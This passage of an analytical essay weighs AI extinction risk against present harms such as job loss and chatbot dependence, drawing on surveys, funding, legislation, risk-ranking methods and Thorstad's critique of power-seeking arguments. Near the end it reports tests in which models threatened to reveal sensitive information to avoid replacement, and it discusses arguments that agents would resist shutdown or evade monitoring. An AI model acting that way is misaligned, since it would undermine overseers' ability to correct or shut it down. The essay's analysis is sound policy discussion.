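If existential headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger Study 3 found a small rise, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any real drop is probably slight. The comparison is imperfect because Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate one statement per type of outcome, while Study 3 was all American and had people rate every statement.

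The impact ratings are also strange, because participants gave existential and immediate risks similar ratings, although extinction would include the loss of every job. They may have given lower ratings to outcomes they didn't believe in, in which case the scale measured plausibility as well as impact. The capability and likelihood ratings are easier to interpret. On both, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones, whatever they had read.

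Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job loss. They didn't test what happens after years of headlines about extinction. They also gave the existential group extra reading, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

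The experiments can't settle the other two versions because participants didn't have to choose between concerns. A participant can rate both job loss and extinction at 9 out of 10, but a minister with room for only one more bill in the legislative programme has to pick one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes the same limitation and leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

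### What people will act on

When surveys make people choose among concerns about AI, extinction tends to rank low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages about AI in which 1,063 Americans repeatedly picked the most and least important item from a short list. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

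In a randomised trial of March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, found that human extinction was the least mobilising of the harms it tested. *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, an account by the messaging service Safe to Say of the research it relies on, says the trial measured which descriptions of harm change people's willingness to act, and not just their concern. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website for financing charitable projects, the lab had proposed to compare harms such as job loss, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction by their effect on people's intentions and on actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

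A mobilisation score therefore compares messages by estimating how ready people are to act on AI after reading about each harm. Someone who considers extinction the worst possible outcome may still see no point in signing a petition about it, and would contribute to a low score. The score also doesn't measure whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to act on other harms, which is what the crowding-out claim requires.

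The lab's later work shows that concern and action can diverge. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of message on 3,493 British adults. Examples of successful protests increased people's willingness to act the most but had the smallest effect on their attitudes. They also raised clicks through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by 2 percentage points. The trial wasn't about AI, but it suggests one reason why extinction might mobilise so few people, which is that they can't picture a local victory over it.

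These results make it unlikely that extinction is drawing public pressure away from present harms. Campaigners who lead with extinction may mostly be hurting their own cause. They may not need to raise it either. Engagious (2026), an American consultancy, found that people supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Agreeing with a policy in a survey takes almost no effort, so this is weaker evidence than a signed petition would be.

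### Research funding

Critics have more reason to worry about donors and institutions, which can have influence without a mass movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending produced specialists who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

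Loi and colleagues warn that emotional manipulation, a present harm, can be neglected when existential risk takes up much of the alignment budget. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, directed to AI safety research, and a British-led alignment project funded by governments, companies and philanthropists. They also cite job advertisements from August 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to seek more researchers for speculative scenarios than for effects on society.

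The $336 million is evidence that the field is well funded, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A donor who pays for alignment research out of fear of extinction might have chosen pandemic prevention as the alternative, not work on algorithmic discrimination. Some of the research also addresses both concerns. A method that stops a model from deceiving its developers may help stop it from flattering a lonely user. If Kolt is right that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety, work on extinction risk and work on present harms probably both lose far more researchers to ordinary AI development than to each other.

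The supply of researchers may be a better place to look for crowding out than funding. New donors can enlarge a budget within a year, but a doctoral student who chooses to study loss of control is not available to study companion apps, and the number of students with the right training is limited. The job advertisements are relevant here, but a few listings from one month can't establish a trend.

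No study appears to have measured whether money for existential risk reduced money for present harms. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 could have served as a natural experiment, because its founders were major donors to work on existential risk. If the two fields compete for the same resources, groups working on present harms should have found it easier to raise money or hire people afterwards. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in every kind of AI risk increased, which makes the effect of FTX's collapse hard to isolate.

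### Legislation

Loi and colleagues' most specific example of political influence is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed an adviser, Max Katz, with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024. This is a plausible route to influence, and voters would hardly notice it. But it would count as crowding out only if it displaced other work, such as a bill on hiring algorithms that Heinrich would otherwise have pursued, and Loi and colleagues don't identify any.

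CEPS notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to extinction in a major speech in 2023, but it weakens its own warning by concluding that the alarm did not sway those who drafted the AI Act. A better European example for the critics is a 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice that dropped large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. Even this isn't a clear case of crowding out, because the list had no fixed length and the drafters could have kept discrimination alongside loss of control.

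American and Chinese laws don't fit the claim well either. California passed SB 53 on catastrophic risk and SB 243 on companion chatbots in the same session. In September 2026, while the companies' warnings were in the news, Governor Newsom signed stricter rules on children's chatbots. China's official texts increasingly discuss human survival, yet its binding rules deal with emotional dependence. A critic could still reply that SB 243 would have been stronger if legislators had had more time for it, and the passage of both bills doesn't refute this.

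Answering that reply would require data on how legislators spend their time, and there seems to be no published count of the hours that committees or their staff spend on each kind of harm. A researcher could make a rough count from public hearing records, but would have to compare legislatures that took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar ones that didn't. A simple count over time would show both subjects rising together as AI became more important.

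### The opposite complaint

People who fear a catastrophe often make the reverse complaint, that attention to visible harms crowds out preparation for rare disasters. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that we could care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Its title refers to its rule for managing risk, which is that a bigger possible disaster deserves serious attention at a lower probability.

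Present harms create political pressure more readily than extinction risk does. The parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot can testify, and a driver displaced by automation can vote, but a prevented catastrophe leaves nobody to thank the government. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He expects politicians to act once it is, because they fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about.

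The surveys support the first half of this complaint, since the public does rank extinction last, but they don't show that present harms pushed it there. People may simply find extinction implausible, as the low likelihood ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest. The EU, California and New York all legislated on catastrophe despite the low public ranking. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test the reverse claim directly, by checking whether people who read about immediate harms became less worried about existential ones, but their article concentrates on the existential headlines.

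## How priorities between the two are set

Even if worry about extinction doesn't reduce worry about chatbots and jobs, a regulator with one budget still has to divide it between them. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report on frontier AI sets out a method for this. A team based in Beijing wrote the report, with contributions from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from researchers abroad, and it doesn't represent any country's position. The method assigns responses to situations rather than ranking harms.

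### Urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference begins with five areas of risk. It rates the evidence and severity of each in words, based on model tests, incident records and expert judgement.

| Area of risk | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, rising fast | Substantial harm already |
| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading and is hard to detect | Substantial harm already, with growing reach |
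| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, and more failures and overreliance | Increasing, possibly significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in work, education and thinking still emerging | Limited now, builds up over time |
| Catastrophic and existential | Mostly capability tests and expert judgement | Some harm emerging, possible consequences severe |

Social alienation falls mostly under the social area, which covers jobs, education, independent judgement and emotional dependence, while loss of control falls under the catastrophic area. The World Internet Conference considers neither the most pressing now, because fraud, fake content and failures in important systems already do more visible damage. A government that debated only alienation and extinction could neglect these current harms.

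The severity ratings don't show which of the two framings deserves more attention. The rating for social harm mostly describes what has happened so far, while the rating for catastrophe includes what might happen. Mass unemployment would also look severe if judged by its worst plausible outcome.

The World Internet Conference adds two judgements to set priorities. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Combining the two judgements gives four responses.

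| | Local effects, or easy to correct | Widespread effects, or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | Contain the harm quickly | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower urgency | Routine oversight and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

Long-term monitoring suits job loss fairly well. Officials would track its effects by occupation and population group, then adjust training and support for people who change jobs. Preventing catastrophe calls for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. The results could lead a developer to restrict or postpone a model, and people would keep the ability to take over from it or shut it down.

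A companion app can pose risks that require different responses at the same time. A user who announces a plan to commit suicide needs help within minutes, but a slow withdrawal from friends across millions of users requires years of monitoring. The World Internet Conference allows risks from the same area to receive different responses.

The priority given to loss of control is less secure than it looks. Little harm has occurred so far, so the urgency of the risk depends almost entirely on how soon people might lose the chance to intervene. Someone who expects superhuman AI within five years will call the risk urgent, while someone who expects it in fifty could put it under monitoring, alongside job loss. Whatever the forecast, the World Internet Conference wants developers to take special caution with work that could lead to superintelligence until they have established adequate safety and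 control.

Both judgements are qualitative, and the World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either. Suppose 300,000 teenagers depend on one app. One official might call the effect local and order the company to fix it, while another might call it widespread and commission a five-year study. The method also doesn't specify how much to spend on each response. China's grading system has a similar gap, and it doesn't list duration or reversibility, which the World Internet Conference considers.

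### Comparing a certain benefit with a small chance

Economists often compare very different programmes by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. In an invented example, two programmes cost the same. Programme A, a crisis service for users of companion apps, is certain to save 200,000 life-years, for instance by preventing the deaths of 4,000 young people with 50 years left each. Programme B pays for safety tests that lower the chance of an AI disaster. The disaster would kill 100 million people with 40 years left each, a loss of 4 billion life-years.

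Programme B saves more life-years on average if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.005 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 0.00005).

If the regulator discounts later losses, B has to lower the chance of disaster by more. At 3% a year, a disaster 20 years away counts as roughly 2.2 billion life-years lost instead of 4 billion, so the required reduction is about 0.009 percentage points.

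No regulator can measure a change that small. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% without Programme B and 0.995% with it. To detect that difference by counting disasters, researchers would have to observe about 62 million worlds with the programme and as many without it, at the usual statistical standards.

Intermediate steps can be measured, such as whether a new test catches 80% of models that evade monitoring when the old one caught 60%. That would halve the number of models that slip through. But estimating how much this lowers the chance of disaster requires knowing how many such models developers will build and how likely each is to cause one.

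The low break-even figure does not by itself justify B. Its supporters can claim an effect of 0.02 points without being refuted, but the programme might also raise the risk, for example by teaching attackers what the tests look for. If there is a 60% chance that B lowers the risk by 0.02 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the average reduction is only 0.004 points, and A is the better choice.

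#### Irreversible harm

The comparison of A and B also treats the decision as final, although regulators can often wait and learn. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being safe and producing 100 units of benefit, and a 10% chance of causing 500 units of irreversible damage. Releasing it now is worth 40 units on average (90 minus 50). Testing it for a year first would reduce the benefit to 90 units but reveal any danger, so waiting is worth 81 units on average (90% of 90).

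If the regulator could withdraw a dangerous model after only 20 units of damage, immediate release would be worth 88, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. The chance of danger is the same in both cases, so the choice changes because people can undo the mistake. Waiting also helps only if the tests find the danger, and tests of AI models may miss it.

This reasoning also applies to harms short of catastrophe. A 14-year-old who spends three years talking mainly to a chatbot can't get those years back, so a regulator may have good reason to restrict companion chatbots for children before long-term studies are finished.

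#### Unequal burdens and other kinds of harm

A total of life-years doesn't show who loses them. A regulator might give children's life-years double weight because children can't properly consent to the risk. If everyone Programme A saves is a child and the disaster would kill mostly adults, the break-even figure roughly doubles to 0.01 points before discounting. The calculation can't determine whether to use double weight, triple weight or no extra weight.

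A count of deaths leaves out loneliness and weakened judgement. Health economists account for illness by counting a year in poor health as less than a full year. If dependence on a companion makes a year of life 2% worse, then 10 million dependent users lose the equivalent of 200,000 life-years annually, as much as Programme A saves. At 0.2%, they lose 20,000. There is no agreed figure for dependence, and it's unclear whom to ask, since many users say they enjoy the service. Some people would also deny that losing one's independent judgement is a loss of health.

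### How experts rank the risks

Governments that can't measure these probabilities can ask specialists to estimate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

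Participants considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

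Participants rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe risks without new safeguards. The average scores of these five differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. Participants put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval is 1,900 times as wide as the 0.005 percentage points that decide between Programmes A and B. It reflects only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong.

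The gap between social harm and catastrophe narrows when participants assume pragmatic measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, falls from 17% to 9%, while the estimate for inequality and unemployment is 11%. This doesn't establish that inequality and unemployment are the greater danger, because different people rated the two risks. Only 66 participants reported expertise in inequality and employment, compared with 125 in misalignment.

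An economic disruption can also meet the definition of catastrophe much more easily than a deadly event can. The definition treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, which values each life at $100,000, whereas US federal agencies typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

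Emotional dependence falls under overreliance, which ranked 20th out of 24 risks by severity on this scale. But when all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be more struck by risks outside their own field, or may care about things the scale misses. The second explanation is plausible here, because the scale's ten kinds of harm include property damage and loss of privacy but not loneliness or weakened judgement.

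Participants did not agree on what to worry about most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% chose them. Participants disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, particularly for misalignment and other risks with no past cases to learn from.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although one of them counted only events with more than 800 million deaths. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much any measure would reduce a risk, so a regulator can't tell from the survey where spending would reduce risk the most.

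#### The European survey

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned a much smaller European panel for *Governing rapid technological change* between April and June 2024. They invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. The study was a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreement rather than reduce it.

In the first round, 22 participants chose up to three risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Concentration of power was the most common choice (55%), followed by disinformation (46%) and discrimination (41%). Job loss and the erosion of people's ability to form their own knowledge were each chosen by 32% of participants, and the safety of advanced AI by 23%. In their comments, several participants said they were more concerned about harms in the near and medium term than about existential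 risk.

The wording of the question seems to have affected how participants ranked the safety of advanced AI. It came joint sixth of eight risks to democracy, fourth of seven emerging issues, and joint second of five aspects of AI governance. A minister could truthfully cite any of these rankings. AI safety may have ranked lowest as a risk to democracy because someone can fear mass death from an engineered virus without calling that a risk to democracy.

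The ranking of the five aspects of governance was also nearly a tie. Average positions ran from 2.81 for transparency and fairness to 3.14 for citizen participation, while random ranking would have put each at about 3. Some participants found ranking difficult because they considered many options equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped rankings from the second round.

### Priorities where AI arrives from abroad

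Only two participants in the survey by Saeri and colleagues reported being based in Africa. Iluobe and Selvan instead studied African priorities by reading 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They judged how much emphasis each gave to development and to safety.

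All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development. Nigeria links AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in Nigeria and Morocco but low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. Most safety passages concerned disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Concentration of power and the dangers of more capable AI received little attention.

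Leaders' statements can also differ from their governments' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its leaders' statements received a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". These ratings reflect what governments emphasise in public, which may differ from what they do.

Poverty is the obvious explanation, since a government that can't supply reliable electricity may put off AI safety until the country is richer. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but raise two objections. First, some of the harms are already happening, so postponing safety leaves people exposed to them. Second, the supposed choice between safety and growth is partly political, because large technology companies influence which problems governments consider important.

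A further reason has nothing to do with poverty. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population considers only its own citizens when it chooses between Programmes A and B. They would lose 40 million of the 4 billion life-years lost in a disaster, so B would have to lower the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points to match A, a hundred times as much as before. A rich country of the same size would get the same answer. A country with no leading AI developer to inspect also has fewer ways to reduce the risk by itself.

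Small countries can therefore reasonably spend their own money on local harms and still want strong international rules on catastrophic risks. Iluobe and Selvan argue for more African involvement in the forums that write those rules, but only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. They also see the two kinds of risk as complementary. Widespread disinformation, for example, can weaken democratic oversight and make it easier for a few people or companies to concentrate power.

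### Whether AI will seek power

Priorities also depend on how strong the case for catastrophe is. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that this idea doesn't support the conclusion that advanced AI will seek power.

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help AI agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the last claim implies a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about the law and other people.

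One argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will probably give AI the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad accepts that they will get goals somewhat wrong, but argues that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no threat to humanity. The documented errors are fairly minor and often come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand human intentions much better than these systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds.

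However, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act. The World Internet Conference cites tests set in fictional companies, in which models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. Those models could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. The tests weaken Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, but threatening an executive in a simulated office is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity.

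Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their simplified model, an agent assigns a value to each possible state of the world. For most ways of assigning those values, the best strategy is to keep options open, and shutdown removes them all. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to resist shutdown.

Thorstad replies that counting possible values doesn't show which values training will produce. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but a well-raised person still isn't likely to harm her. Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most agents would go there. So either the danger has an easy solution, or counting options is a poor guide to what an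 intelligent agent will do.

On policy, Thorstad cautiously concludes that doubts about catastrophe "may make it relatively more attractive to address other causes", including poverty, climate change and present harms from AI.

#### How much the doubts should change

An invented calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, six claims have to hold:

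1. Building powerful AI agents becomes feasible.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.
4. Some unsafe agents seek power over people.
5. This grows until all of humanity is disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 26% chance. Thorstad's objections mainly concern how hard it is to build safe agents and whether unsafe ones seek power. If those two claims each have a 30% chance instead, the total falls to just under 4%.

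Suppose Programme B's effect shrinks in proportion. A 0.1-point reduction in the chance of disaster becomes 0.014 points, and Programme B still beats Programme A. A 0.05-point reduction becomes 0.007 points, and which programme is better then depends on the discount rate. Thorstad's argument could therefore change which safety projects deserve money without making the whole subject a low priority.

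#### The reply from precaution

Someone who favours precaution can reply that a failed argument for danger isn't evidence of safety. Thorstad thinks unusually large public concern needs an unusually strong argument, which puts the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. The World Internet Conference puts that burden on those who want to build superintelligence. People who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about policy because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

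Precaution can also be justified by dangers that don't require a power-seeking AI and that Thorstad's argument doesn't address. People could use an obedient model to make a biological weapon, and societies could gradually lose influence even while every system follows its instructions.

But a rule that counts every possible disaster, however unlikely, gives a regulator no basis for ignoring any of them. A regulator might, for instance, try to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between a decision's result and the best result available. If it funds A and a disaster follows that B would have prevented, the regret is almost 4 billion life-years. If it funds B and no disaster was coming, the regret is 200,000 life-years. The regulator would therefore fund B even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, and would also fund a programme against any other imaginable disaster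 of the same size.

Precaution is more useful when regulators consider burden and reversibility. Testing a model before release or postponing it by a few months is a relatively small burden, and a regulator can end either if the danger turns out to be minor. A permanent ban on a whole line of research needs much better evidence. The same standard supports temporary limits on children's use of AI romantic companions, because the long-term effects are also uncertain and perhaps irreversible.

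### Ways to avoid a single ranking

Governments can set priorities without deciding whether loneliness is worse than a small chance of disaster. They can divide funding in advance, guarantee some protection against each harm, or set conditions under which they will reconsider those priorities.

#### Separate budgets

If a legislature sets separate budgets for social harms and catastrophic risks, officials can choose projects within each category without a common unit for loneliness and extinction. Suppose an AI office receives $10 million for each. Officials can compare a study of teenage users with a study of elderly ones for the first budget, since both measure loneliness, and compare two ways of stopping an AI agent from copying itself for the second.

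The division is still a judgement about priorities, but legislators make it in public. It can also waste money, because a side that runs out of good projects may fund bad ones to protect next year's budget. Letting the office move up to a fifth of either budget each year, and publish its reasons, would reduce this waste.

The two budgets can come from different taxpayers. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, participants considered users and the affected public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility for reducing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. A charge on developers could fund safety tests without taking money from counselling or retraining. New York already makes large developers help fund the office that oversees them.

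#### Minimum protections

A government can also require some protection against every harm before it compares programmes. It might require a crisis protocol in every companion app, notice and retraining for workers whom AI replaces, and a shutdown mechanism that works without an agent's cooperation. A suicidal teenager would then get help even if someone claimed that the money could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 points, and the shutdown requirement would stay in place even if a minister found chatbots a more popular subject.

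These minimums are better defined as actions than as probabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Engineers can estimate a dam's risk using records of past failures, but AI has no such record, so a legal limit of, say, 1% would mostly start arguments about whose estimate to use. By contrast, an inspector can check whether a shutdown mechanism works in a test.

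Each minimum standard costs money, so a long list can use up the whole budget. Standards can also conflict. For example, detecting suicidal users requires a company to analyse private conversations, which a strict privacy rule might forbid. A short list covering the most serious harms would leave more room to respond to new evidence.

#### Triggers for reopening the decision

Any division of money will become outdated. The World Internet Conference recommends regular review, and a new assessment after developments such as a large increase in use, a move into high-impact settings or a cluster of similar incidents. Better safeguards could also move a risk back to routine oversight. The conference gives no numbers for these changes, as with urgency and consequences, so officials could always decide that an increase wasn't large enough.

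More specific triggers might look like these invented ones.

| Harm | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Companion dependence | A trial finds that users are still lonelier six months after they stop | A review of design rules for adults |
| Job loss | Hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations falls 10% behind other occupations in a year | A vote on money for retraining |
| Loss of control | A model evades its monitoring in ordinary use, even without causing damage | A pause in that model's use until outside testers report |

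The triggers for regulating AI companions and AI's effects on jobs can be based on evidence of harm, because there is usually time to respond. The trigger for loss of control over AI has to take effect before serious damage occurs, so it will sometimes stop a harmless model. Lawmakers have to decide in advance how many false alarms they will accept.

A simple count of incidents would make a poor trigger. The World Internet Conference reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 already exceeded the 2025 total. But these records come from media reports, so the count can rise because journalists pay more attention.

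Reports from companies would be more informative, but many governments lack a reliable way to collect them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, a model could evade its monitoring without any regulator hearing of it, and the government would not revisit its priorities.
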